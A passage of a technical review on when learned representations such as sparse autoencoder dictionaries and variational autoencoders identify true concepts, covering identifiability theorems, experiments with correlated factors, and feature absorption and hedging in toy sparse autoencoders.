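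Far fewer patterns can be enough. Hillar and Sommer derived bounds on the amount of data needed in 2015, and a short argument shows which patterns matter when every input has exactly m active concepts. It starts from two dictionaries of the same size, both with a spark above 2m, that reconstruct the data perfectly with at most m active units.

1. Take all inputs with the same m active concepts. If their values vary freely, these inputs fill part of an m-dimensional subspace.
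2. The other dictionary has finitely many sets of m units, and each set spans one subspace. They can cover these inputs only if one of them spans the same subspace.
3. The subspaces of two patterns intersect exactly in the span of the directions they share, because the directions involved number at most 2m and are therefore independent. The same holds in the other dictionary.
4. If all the patterns that contain concept i have nothing else in common, their subspaces intersect in a single line. One unit of the other dictionary must point along that line.

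The last step works for every concept if, for any two concepts, each sometimes occurs without the other. Sparse shift autoencoders place the same requirement on the changes within pairs. This requirement allows very strong correlation. For example, if 4,096 concepts are arranged in a circle and each input activates 40 consecutive concepts, only 4,096 patterns are possible and adjacent concepts correlate at 0.97, but the dictionary is still unique.

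The table applies both requirements to the kinds of dependence from the first section, assuming that the remaining concepts vary freely.

| Kind of dependence | Does every set of m concepts occur? | Does each concept occur without the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all combinations possible | Yes | Yes |
| Mutual exclusion (cow; camel) | No | Yes |
| Hierarchy (animal; cow) | No | Only the animal |
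| Perfect co-occurrence (cow; grass) | No | Neither |

If cow and grass always occur together, the data determine only the plane that their directions span. In a hierarchy, every pattern with a cow also contains an animal. The direction of "animal" is then unique, but the cow unit can point anywhere in the plane of the two directions except along "animal". If it points along their sum, the result is the absorbing dictionary.

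Uniqueness also depends on the requirement that exactly m concepts are active. Suppose two concepts are never active together but the learner allows two active units. Any two independent directions in their plane can then reconstruct every input. A limit that is too high can therefore make the solution non-unique, whereas the limit in *Sparse but Wrong* caused mixing because it was too low. Real inputs surely differ in how many concepts they contain, so no single limit fits them all.

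### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the spark with a condition that users can estimate. It builds on the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z, where D is the learned dictionary with columns of length 1. If δ is below 1, no nonzero code in this set can give a zero activation, so the columns involved are independent. A small δ also limits the effect of reconstruction errors. Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for sets of units that arise by combining the active units of two real inputs.

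Their theorem also makes three assumptions about the codes:

- For each unit, two independently drawn inputs sometimes have that unit and no other in common.
- For any two units, one input sometimes activates the first and another input the second, with no active unit in common.
- Within each pattern of active units, the values have a positive density over some region.

Under these conditions, two SAEs with small enough reconstruction errors on almost all inputs have nearly the same directions and codes, up to order and sign. Nelson and colleagues recently corrected the third assumption after finding, while formalising the proof in the proof assistant Lean, that their original version was too weak. The new version excludes units that only switch between zero and a fixed value.

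The theorem guarantees only that training runs agree with each other, which is called statistical identifiability. An SAE with separate units for "animal" and "cow" violates the first assumption, because any two inputs that share the cow unit also share the animal unit. An SAE with units for "cow" and "animal other than a cow" can satisfy it. Two runs could therefore agree perfectly on an absorbing dictionary. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their models recover the true concepts.

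To estimate how well a dictionary meets the isometry condition, they take the 80 units that respond most strongly to an input, twice the number allowed to be active. For each unit they sum the squared cosines with the other 79, then average these sums over the 80 units. The expected value for random directions in 768 dimensions is 0.10. An ordinary SAE on the language model Pythia-160M scored 0.18, and adding this measure to the training loss lowered the score to 0.11.

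This average is a weak check on δ, because δ depends on the worst case. The measure equals the mean squared distance between the cosine matrix's 80 eigenvalues and 1. A zero eigenvalue means that the directions are linearly dependent, but it adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the measure. The condition can therefore fail completely even with a score of 0.11.

The tests compare four SAEs with 4,096 units each. The baseline keeps the 40 largest unit values. The second keeps the 40 largest in absolute value, so units can be negative. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty just described, and the fourth also computes its code in five steps instead of one. The table gives the average cosine between matched directions from two runs, followed by the overlap of their active units (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

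| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.61; 0.11 | 0.81; 0.40 | 0.84; 0.52 |
| Signed units | 0.94; 0.49 | 0.87; 0.63 | 0.86; 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93; 0.49 | 0.86; 0.53 | 0.85; 0.59 |
| iSAE, five-step encoder | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.80; 0.38 | 0.81; 0.36 |

The synthetic data in this comparison consisted of 4,096 concepts with random directions. The five-step encoder made runs on this data almost identical, but it gave the least agreement between runs on both real models, even though it reconstructed their activations best. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions.

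The synthetic test also provides little evidence about dependence, because the concept values were independent Gaussians, of which only the 40 largest in magnitude were kept. About half of the kept values were therefore negative, which puts the baseline at a disadvantage because its units can only be positive. On a benchmark that tests whether SAE units predict known concepts in Pythia, all four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909, with the baseline slightly ahead, so greater agreement between runs did not make the units better at matching those concepts.

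### Anchor features

Conditions on the mixing map restrict which parts of the data each concept affects. One of the simplest uses anchor features, which Gemma Moran and coauthors introduced in 2022. An anchor feature is a coordinate of the data that depends on only one concept, and the condition requires at least two per concept. Without noise, two anchors of the same concept always determine each other. Anchors of different concepts do so only if the concepts determine each other, so concepts that are merely correlated can still be told apart.

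Anchors alone do not always identify the concepts. Let the data be (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂, z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₂). The concepts z₁ and z₂ have two anchors each, but so do z₁ and the blend z₁ + z₂. If the distribution of the concepts is unrestricted, both descriptions fit the data equally well. A theorem based on anchors therefore needs a further assumption that excludes such duplicated blends.

The condition suits data whose coordinates have separate meanings, such as gene expression levels. It fits network activations poorly because, as Squires and Ravikumar note, a single coordinate typically combines many human-interpretable features. Requiring two anchors per concept would also limit a 768-dimensional layer to 384 concepts, which rules out superposition.

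### Disjoint influence on the input

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, 2022) let the pixels that each concept affects vary from one picture to the next. They start from a trained encoder whose activations are an invertible linear mixture of the concepts, and look for a matrix M that undoes the mixing. Their main condition, disjoint mechanisms, is that no pixel of a given picture responds to small changes in two different concepts. This means that no two columns of the Jacobian, the matrix of these responses with one row per pixel and one column per concept, are nonzero in the same row.

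For a worked example, take a picture with four pixels. The animal z₁ sets the first two and the background z₂ sets the other two, so that x = (z₁, z₁, z₂, z₂). The Jacobian has the columns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The encoder only needs to average each pair of pixels, and the sensitivities of its units to the pixels are then

| Unit | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
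| Animal, z₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blend, z₁ + 0.5z₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Blend, 0.5z₁ + z₂ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two units respond to different pixels, while both blends respond to all four. A unit that gives any weight to the animal responds to pixels 1 and 2, so if two units share no pixels, only one of them can contain the animal. The same is true of the background. Invertibility requires both concepts to appear somewhere, so each unit contains exactly one. This argument holds for a single picture and does not depend on how often cows stand on grass.

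It does need the encoder to ignore changes that no concept can produce. Suppose the encoder computed the animal as (x₁ + x₂)/2 + x₃ − x₄. The last two terms cancel in every real picture, so the unit's values would still be correct, but its sensitivities would wrongly include the background pixels. Leemann and colleagues call an encoder faithful if it has no such sensitivities. Strong correlation may make a faithful encoder less likely, because training on pictures where grass nearly always accompanies cows does little to penalize using the grass.

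Many concepts share pixels. Lighting affects the whole picture, and an animal's colour and shape affect the same region. A second condition, independent mechanisms, requires only that the columns of the Jacobian be orthogonal. But in the example above, z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ also have orthogonal sensitivities, so one picture is no longer enough to identify the concepts. Leemann and colleagues therefore require the relative strengths of the concepts' effects to change between two pictures. If the animal's effect on its pixels doubles in the second picture, the animal unit's sensitivities halve, and the sum and difference no longer have orthogonal sensitivities.

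In two tests with artificial images and exact encoders, each criterion recovered the concepts perfectly on the images built to satisfy it and failed on the others, confirming the theorems. Leemann and colleagues then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on Shapes3D, a set of rendered images with six known factors, after making two of the factors moderately correlated. Across the four models and three pairs of factors, the DCI score averaged 0.58 for the autoencoders' own units, 0.51 after ICA and 0.63 after the search for disjoint influence. This search improved on the original units in 11 of 12 cases, by at most 29%, and lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56 in the other.

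In another test, the concepts were Gaussian and the correlation between floor and background colour varied. Both criteria scored about 0.145 higher than the autoencoder's own units up to a correlation of 0.85. At higher correlations the lead disappeared, possibly because the autoencoder had already merged the two concepts, which no linear unmixing can undo.

The effect of correlation is clearest in the results for a six-unit image classifier. Smaller values of s mean stronger correlation, and the figures are DCI scores.

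| Units | s = 0.1 | s = 0.15 | s = 0.2 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| ICA | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

ICA lost about half its score when the concepts became correlated, as the theory predicts. The disjoint criterion had no such drop, but its scores were low even without correlation, where its theorem should apply equally well. So the images or the encoder must have violated other assumptions. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real applications do not strictly meet these assumptions.

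A user can partly check the condition by computing the encoder's sensitivities. If no matrix M makes them disjoint, either some concepts share pixels or the encoder is not faithful. Language models probably fail the test, since one word can convey both sentiment and formality. The theorem also assumes as many dimensions as concepts, so it does not cover superposition. In a test on bird photographs, Leemann and colleagues looked for only 30 concepts in 512 dimensions. Some of the resulting units matched annotated attributes such as a white body, but the dataset has no complete list of true concepts to compare them with.

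### Functional orthogonality

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) use orthogonal Jacobian columns to identify concepts without a pretrained encoder. They argue that this orthogonality defines a separate concept, whether or not the concepts are statistically independent. Their theorem for dependent concepts guarantees recovery up to order and an invertible function of each concept.

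Orthogonality alone does not identify the concepts. If the data are positions of a ball on a field, the coordinates x and y have orthogonal effects, but so do the distance and angle from one corner. To choose between such descriptions, Simon and colleagues also assume that all combinations of concept values are possible. On a rectangular field this favours x and y, because the largest possible distance depends on the angle. On a field shaped like a quarter of a ring, it would favour distance and angle.

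This second assumption is factorised support, which applies to continuous concepts with limited ranges. Orthogonality supplies what factorised support lacked for nonlinear mixing, because it rules out the twisted square that refuted Wang and Jordan's original theorem. If the true mixing map is the identity, the effects of the twisted units are 58 degrees away from perpendicular at a point halfway between the centre and the edge of the twisted region, so they violate the orthogonality condition.

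The proof also needs a third assumption, which the abstract does not mention. If two models fit the same data and both have orthogonal effects, then at each point a rotation R relates the directions in which their concepts act. The proof uses the factorised support to show that the corners, edges and faces of one model's box of concept values map to those of the other's. Along each edge, R must then be a fixed reordering of the concepts, possibly with sign changes. To extend this to the interior, Simon and colleagues assume that R has "no purely joint variation", meaning that if all its derivatives with respect to single concepts vanish at some point, its mixed derivatives vanish there too. The maps are real-analytic, so their derivatives at one point determine them everywhere, and R is therefore constant.

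Simon and colleagues justify the extra assumption by arguing that an effect that several concepts produce jointly, but none produces individually, would belong to no concept. But the assumption restricts how any two models in the class relate, so it is open to the objection Ghosh and colleagues raised against Wang and Jordan's revised theorem. The proof also depends on the edges of the box, where all concepts but one take extreme values. Under strong correlation, many of those combinations are too rare to appear in a dataset.

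If network activations are linear in the concepts, as SAEs assume, functional orthogonality requires the concept directions to be perpendicular. A 768-dimensional layer can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, violates this requirement. Even without superposition, finding that a learned decoder's directions are perpendicular would not validate its units, because rotating those directions together keeps them perpendicular.

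Simon and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with three, six or nine concepts. They trained 720 normalizing flows, invertible networks that model a probability distribution. Flows without a penalty on non-orthogonal effects fitted the data but did not recover the concepts. With the penalty, recovery was often close to perfect and about as good for dependent concepts as for independent ones. The dependent data was built to allow all combinations of concepts, and the true mixing map always had orthogonal effects. The experiment therefore shows only that the method works when these two assumptions hold.

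Simon and colleagues also experimented with variational autoencoders, which usually assume a factorised prior and noise that is independent across units given the input. Earlier work had proved that the noise assumption pushes the decoder towards orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues replaced the noise model with a more flexible one and kept the prior. On two standard image datasets with independent factors, the disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 and from 0.53 to 0.18. Much of the success of these autoencoders may therefore come from orthogonality instead of the independence prior. When the factors are correlated, the prior penalises the correct units but the pressure towards orthogonal effects need not, so the two can conflict.

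## Experiments on image models trained with correlated factors

The theory does not show which of these two influences on a variational autoencoder is stronger in practice. Träuble and colleagues tested this in 2021 by training models on the same kinds of image with different amounts of correlation between concepts. Roth and colleagues later extended the design to more concepts and used it to test their penalty based on factorised support.

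### Images with a chosen correlation

The main dataset, Shapes3D, contains images of an object in a room. Its six concepts are floor colour, wall colour, object colour, object size, object shape and viewing angle (azimuth). According to *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024), its 480,000 images include every combination of values exactly once, so the concepts are independent. Träuble and colleagues also used dSprites (images of simple flat shapes) and MPI3D (images of a robot arm).

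To correlate two concepts, they drew combinations of values with probability proportional to exp(−(z₁ − z₂)²/2σ²), the formula from the section on support. For size, which has eight values, and azimuth, which has 15, the formula gives correlations of about 0.81 at σ = 0.2, 0.45 at σ = 0.4 and 0.19 at σ = 0.7. The other concepts remained independent.

This design can show that correlation causes mixing, because the images of each combination stay the same and only their frequencies change. Varying σ shows how the effect depends on the strength of the correlation. The uncorrelated pairs in the same network are a control, since a network that is bad at separating concepts in general should mix those too.

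Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models. Of these, 2,880 were unsupervised and covered six kinds of variational autoencoder, each trained with six hyperparameter settings and five random seeds on 16 versions of the data. The rest learned from pairs of images.

### How the correlated concepts mix

To measure mixing, the team computed an entanglement score for each pair of concepts:

1. Train decision trees on 10,000 examples to predict each concept from the units, and record how important each unit is for each concept.
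2. Link a unit to a concept if its importance exceeds a threshold.
3. Lower the threshold until the links connect the two concepts through shared units. The threshold at that point is the pair's score.

A high score means that the two concepts share units that matter for predicting both. The table gives averages over 180 models.

| Dataset and pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
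|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3D, median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two joints of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| MPI3D, median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

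On Shapes3D, the score for size and azimuth rises steadily with the correlation, while the scores for other pairs hardly change. The score also rises on the other two datasets, but much less. Scores on those datasets are higher even without correlation, so the models may already separate the concepts so poorly that correlation makes little difference.

All six kinds of autoencoder showed the effect on Shapes3D. At σ = 0.2, their average scores for size and azimuth ranged from 0.28 to 0.48. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which add an explicit penalty on dependence between units, had the lowest scores without correlation (0.03 and 0.05) and the highest at σ = 0.2 (0.48 and 0.41). One would expect this if encouraging units to be independent helps to separate independent concepts but mixes dependent ones.

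When the correlation was strong, one unit usually followed the line of correlation, so raising it changed size and azimuth in the same direction. A second unit moved across this line, changing them in opposite directions. For two concepts on the same scale, these are the directions of their sum and difference, which are also their principal components. Träuble and colleagues note an earlier theoretical result by Rolínek and colleagues (2019) that variational autoencoders tend to find such components locally. As an earlier section showed, sum and difference units have an MCC of only 0.63 at a correlation of 0.80.

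Moving the second unit through its full range mostly produced combinations of size and azimuth that occur in the training data, so the images looked normal. A user who looks only at such images may not notice the problem.

The usual disentanglement scores also did not reveal the mixing. When Träuble and colleagues averaged over all concepts, they found no clear trend with σ in any of the scores, whether or not the test images were correlated. The definition of the DCI disentanglement score explains why. Suppose a model has six units for six concepts. Four units each encode one concept perfectly, and each of the other two is equally important for predicting the two remaining concepts. Each blended unit then scores 1 − log₆2 = 0.61, and the average over all six units is still 0.87. Computed for the two blended concepts alone, the score is 0. When the team restricted the scores to the correlated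 pair, DCI did reveal the mixing, but the other scores showed a weak trend or none.

### Repair with labels and with pairs

The sum and difference still determine both concepts, so this kind of mixing should be reversible with labels. Träuble and colleagues selected the two most relevant units, fitted a linear regression from them to size and azimuth, and replaced the units' values with its predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2 and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4.

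Increasing the number of labels to 10,000 barely helped. The score at σ = 0.2 was still 0.15, nearly twice its value without correlation, so a shortage of labels does not explain the remaining mixing. It probably remains because the units are not exactly linear functions of the concepts. Linear regression also fails when more than two units share the correlated concepts, or when a concept such as colour has no natural order. For those cases, the team tried a small neural network with 1,000 labels. It reduced the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but for size and azimuth it reached only 0.26, which was worse than linear regression.

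The mixed models also handled combinations that had almost no chance of appearing in training, such as a small object seen at the largest azimuth. In the model the team examined most closely, the decoder reconstructed these images well. The codes for these images continued the grid that the training images formed in the two mixed units, although the grid was not aligned with the units' axes. Success on unseen combinations is therefore weak evidence that each unit follows a single concept.

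Training on pairs of images worked much better than training on single images. The method, described earlier, came from Locatello and colleagues' work on weak supervision. Each pair differed in one randomly chosen concept. The model estimated which units had stayed the same and averaged their values across the two images.

These pairs preserved the correlation. If size changed, for example, its new value was drawn from the distribution of sizes that normally occur at that azimuth, so the change was usually small. At every strength of correlation, the models trained with pairs still had much better disentanglement scores than those trained without them, and the scores were often perfect. This agrees with the theory of sparse changes and suggests that the method works under weaker conditions than those of its theorem, which assumes independent concepts.

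The result is less surprising because the pairs suited the method. Every pair changed exactly one concept, and the team set the method to expect one changing unit. Edits that usually change a second concept as well would be a harder test.

Another 1,020 models learned from pairs in which an intervention could break the correlation. In one version, the changed concept took any value with equal probability, as if a hidden common cause had produced the correlation. In another, one correlated concept caused the other, so only the cause could change freely. These models did about as well as models trained on pairs that preserved the correlation, including at σ = 0.1.

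### Testing the factorised-support penalty

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models, many of them on data with more correlation than in the earlier study. They correlated up to three separate pairs of concepts at σ = 0.1, which gives two ten-valued colours a correlation of about 0.95. They also tried a shared confounder, a single concept correlated with all the others at σ = 0.2. If wall colour is the confounder, for example, object size and floor colour are also correlated with each other, because both follow wall colour.

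The scores below are DCI disentanglement on uncorrelated test images, as percentages. Each is the median over at least ten random seeds on Shapes3D, with wall colour as the confounder. The support penalty is the Hausdorff penalty from an earlier section, which discourages recombinations of unit values that lie far from any observed combination.

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | Shared confounder |
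|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Support penalty without a factorised prior | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 63.8 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with support penalty | 85.7 | 75.2 | 68.3 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

The β-VAE's score does not fall when only one pair is correlated, which fits the earlier finding that an average over six concepts can hide one mixed pair. With three correlated pairs or a shared confounder, the mixing affects too many concepts for the average to hide it.

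Adding the support penalty raised the score of both autoencoders in every column. The largest gain was for the β-VAE with a shared confounder, from 38.0 to 63.5. But the penalty also raised the β-VAE's score by 20.5 points when the factors were uncorrelated, more than the 9 to 12 points it added with one, two or three correlated pairs. Most of the benefit may therefore come from a general improvement in training that has little to do with dependence.

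If the penalty made a model robust to dependence, we would expect correlation to lower its score by less. Between no correlation and three correlated pairs, the β-VAE's score fell by 33.6 points without the penalty and 43.3 with it, nearly half of the initial score in both cases. When wall colour was the shared confounder, the penalty reduced the drop from 32.7 points to 27.7. However, when object shape was the confounder, in a version reported in Roth and colleagues' appendix, the β-VAE scored 46.8 without the penalty and 59.7 with it, so the drop was larger with the penalty (31.5 points) than without it (23.9).

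The correlation is also so strong that the penalty probably did not work for the reason given in the theory. At σ = 0.1, the most unusual combinations of factor values are too rare ever to appear in training, as calculated in an earlier section. At σ = 0.2, they are about four millionths as likely as matching values, so almost no batch of 64 images contains one. The penalty may instead work by spreading the codes more evenly or by supplementing the autoencoder's other biases.

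Absolute scores were much lower on the other datasets. On MPI3D, the best score was 32.8 without correlation and 16.1 with a shared confounder. The best setting there used the support penalty alone, because tuning reduced the weight of the factorised prior to zero. On dSprites, the β-VAE's score fell from 32.2 to 9.5 when the object's horizontal and vertical positions were correlated. The penalty raised it to 19.7, but a score that low still indicates a badly mixed representation.

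The penalty worked better in practice when applied to pairs of units than to all units at once, although the joint version should be better in theory. Without correlation, the pairwise version scored 76.9, compared with 66.6 for a joint version that sampled 800,000 recombinations of all the units. With three correlated pairs of factors, the scores were 48.0 and 40.9. Roth and colleagues attribute the difference to the training signal, since each pair of units contributes its own largest distance while the joint version has only one.

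A model can have a high DCI disentanglement score without keeping all the concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 for an encoder that identifies some concepts perfectly and drops the rest, because dropped concepts have no weight in the average. This probably does not explain the penalty's benefit, since Roth and colleagues found that the penalty also made the concepts easier to predict from the units. The improvement was greatest when the correlations in the training and test data differed most.

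### What these datasets leave out

The parameter σ changes both the correlation and the set of combinations likely to appear in training, so we can't tell from these experiments whether mixing comes from the correlation itself or from the missing combinations. One could separate the two by drawing 5% of the training images uniformly and the rest from the correlated distribution, so that unusual combinations would still appear when the correlation was strong. The sampling formula also makes extreme values rarer. At σ = 0.2, for example, the smallest size appears in 8.6% of images instead of 12.5%.

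Träuble and colleagues studied only linear correlations, and they caution against applying the results to strongly nonlinear ones. The datasets also have at most a handful of concepts, and each concept has a value in every image. An object always has a size and a colour, for example, so no concept is a child of another, and none is absent most of the time. The experiments therefore don't cover the hierarchies that cause absorption, or layers that represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

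All of these models learned from pixels and had ten units, more than the number of known concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead receives a trained network's activations, in which the concepts may already be mixed. Mixing in a variational autoencoder is evidence of how correlated data affects that kind of training, but not of how often language models or large image models mix their concepts.

### Newer methods on the same images

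Researchers still test new methods on the uncorrelated datasets. *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026), for example, follows the standard protocol on Shapes3D and Cars3D and uses every combination of concepts. Such tests reveal little about dependence, but they can check whether the support penalty has a general benefit.

Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, using Roth and colleagues' code library. On Shapes3D without added correlation, the β-VAE scored 69.7 for disentanglement, close to the earlier median of 70.7. With the support penalty, it scored 70.6, compared with 91.2 in the earlier study. The new scores are means over ten seeds, with a standard error of 4.8 for the penalised model, and the two studies may have searched different hyperparameters. Pascal Vincent is an author of both papers, so the team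 running the new comparison was familiar with the penalty. The discrepancy suggests that the 20-point gain depends heavily on training details.

Their own method, Cliff, scored 80.3. It trains the units to have the density jumps assumed by the team's earlier theorem on quantized factors, which allows correlated concepts. In a test on images of two balls whose positions had such jumps in density, Cliff had an MCC of 0.71, versus 0.61 for a penalty based on Wang and Jordan's support score. Neither test varied the strength of the correlation.

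The same team had already compared the support penalty with a linear version of their method in *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors*. On synthetic data with correlated concepts and a non-factorised support, the support penalty recovered the concepts only up to a rotation. The same happened on data with a factorised support, although the exact penalty would favour the correct units there. This second failure must therefore come from estimating the penalty on a sample or from the training procedure.

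The most encouraging newer result comes from *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), which repeats Roth and colleagues' tests with correlated pairs of factors on Shapes3D. The method recombines parts of learned codes according to chosen rules and trains the model to produce valid images from the recombined codes. It does not require the units to be statistically independent. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

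| Correlated pairs at σ = 0.1 | DCI | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.837 ± 0.105 | 0.975 ± 0.059 |
| One | 0.798 ± 0.082 | 0.930 ± 0.061 |
| Two | 0.806 ± 0.060 | 0.997 ± 0.002 |
| Three | 0.801 ± 0.024 | 0.965 ± 0.030 |

The new method's DCI score falls by less than 0.04 between no correlation and three correlated pairs, whereas the β-VAE's fell by 0.34 in Roth and colleagues' experiments. The best method in Roth and colleagues' table reached only 0.516 with three pairs. The new method seems much less sensitive to correlation, though there were only three seeds and the standard deviation without correlation is larger than the fall. The paper describes the setting as a correlation of 0.1, but 0.1 is the value of σ, so the test is much harder than it would be with a correlation of 0.1.

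The gap between the two studies may not come entirely from the new objective, because the models and the choice of correlated concepts may also differ. In Roth and colleagues' appendix, β-TCVAE's score with one correlated pair at σ = 0.1 ranged from 62.0 to 71.1 depending on which two concepts they correlated and in which direction, so the choice of concepts alone can affect the results.

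## Experiments on sparse autoencoders with known synthetic features

Unlike the image datasets in the previous section, synthetic activations can include hierarchies, concepts that are usually absent, and more concepts than dimensions. Researchers make and use them in four steps:

1. Choose a direction for each concept.
2. For each input, draw which concepts are present, using set frequencies and a set correlation or hierarchy.
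3. Draw a strength for every concept that is present, and add up the directions scaled by these strengths.
4. Train an SAE on the sums, then compare its units with the true directions and with the record of which concepts were present.

Knowing the directions also lets researchers build a correct SAE by hand and compute its loss. If a trained SAE is wrong but has a lower loss than this one, the problem is the objective, and if its loss is higher, training failed to find the better solution.

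### Too few active units

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with five concepts that have perpendicular directions in a 20-dimensional space. Each is present in 40% of inputs, so an input contains two concepts on average. The first concept correlates positively with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest unit values across a whole batch. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. It keeps 1,000 values per batch of 500 inputs, which is about the number of concept occurrences in the batch.

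A second SAE had an L0 of 1.8, so it kept only 900 values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started it from the correct dictionary, so any errors came from training. The units for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of the first concept but no component of one another. When the correlations were negative, the components of the first concept were negative too.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider negative correlations particularly harmful because they are common in language. For example, a unit for French poetry might contain a negative component of "Harry Potter". But two concepts that each occur in 0.1% of inputs, and never occur together, have a correlation of only −0.001. If mixing depends on covariance, as in the one-unit example from an earlier section, each such component would be tiny, although a unit could contain thousands of them.

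The larger toy model has 50 concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and frequencies that fall from 34.5% to 5%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but the frequencies add up to 9.9 if they fall linearly, so one of these figures is probably slightly off. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the concepts. At an L0 of 5, every unit mixed concepts, and the units for the most frequent concepts were the worst. At an L0 of 18, some units mixed concepts, but many were still correct.

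At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. The wrong dictionary therefore scores better on the objective. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and favouring the design with the lowest curve. Below the true L0, this method would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

### Finding the right sparsity level

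What an SAE learns also depends on whether its L0 starts too high or too low. In the 50-concept model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained one SAE whose L0 fell gradually from 20 to the correct value of 11, and another whose L0 rose from 2 to 11. The first learned the correct directions, but the second still had many wrong ones at the end, even though it spent its final 5,000 training steps at the correct L0. If the true L0 is unknown, starting too high therefore seems safer than starting too low.

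To find the right level without knowing the concepts, they propose the average overlap between decoder directions,

c = average over all pairs i < j of |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|,

where wᵢ is the direction that unit i adds. If several units contain part of the same concept, their directions overlap and c rises. In the toy model, c was lowest at the true L0 of 11. On the language model Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way matched the level at which a few units could best predict labelled concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

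A dictionary with a low c can still be wrong, because c stays at 0 when perpendicular directions rotate together. Absorption can also raise c, since the absorbing unit for "cow" has a cosine of 0.71 with the "animal" unit, and changing L0 may not remove the absorption. If a network gives related concepts similar directions, the correct dictionary has a positive c, and a wrong one could have a lower c.

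### Hedging, absorption and nested SAEs

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso introduced the term "feature hedging" in 2025 for the mixed directions that lower reconstruction error when an SAE is too narrow. In a hierarchy, hedging adds part of the child's direction to the parent's unit, whereas absorption adds the parent's direction to the child's unit. Hedging requires only a correlation, positive or negative, but absorption requires one concept to imply the other at least most of the time. Widening the SAE gives the child its own unit, which removes the reason for hedging but makes absorption possible.

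Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are meant to learn general concepts before specific ones. They order their units and require the first few to reconstruct the input on their own, then the first few hundred, and so on. The loss is the sum of the errors of these nested SAEs:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m units. This discourages absorption, because a parent's unit that stays silent on its children leaves a large error when the child's unit isn't available. But the smallest nested SAEs are also narrow, which encourages hedging.

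A two-unit example shows both effects. Suppose a parent feature a occurs in 10% of inputs and its child feature b in 2%, and their directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The first unit must work both alone and together with the second. It has the value 1 whenever the parent is present, except in the absorbing dictionary. The frequencies are invented, and the errors are calculated from them.

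| Dictionary | Error with the first unit only | Error with both units | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbing: a (silent when b is present) and a + b | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Correct: a and b | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Hedging: a + 0.11b and b | 0.0168 | 0.0010 | 0.0178 |

An ordinary SAE minimises only the error with both units, so the first two dictionaries tie, and adding a sparsity penalty gives absorption the lower loss. The nested loss is lower for the correct dictionary than for absorption, but lower still when the parent direction includes a little of the child. This mixing grows as the child accounts for more of the parent's occurrences. If b occurs in 8% of inputs instead of 2%, a dictionary with a + 0.89b as its first direction has a nested loss of 0.018, compared with 0.080 for the correct dictionary. Its second unit subtracts b when the parent occurs without the child.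 The first unit detects every animal, but using it to add "animal" to an activation would add almost as much "cow".

### A benchmark with 16,384 concepts

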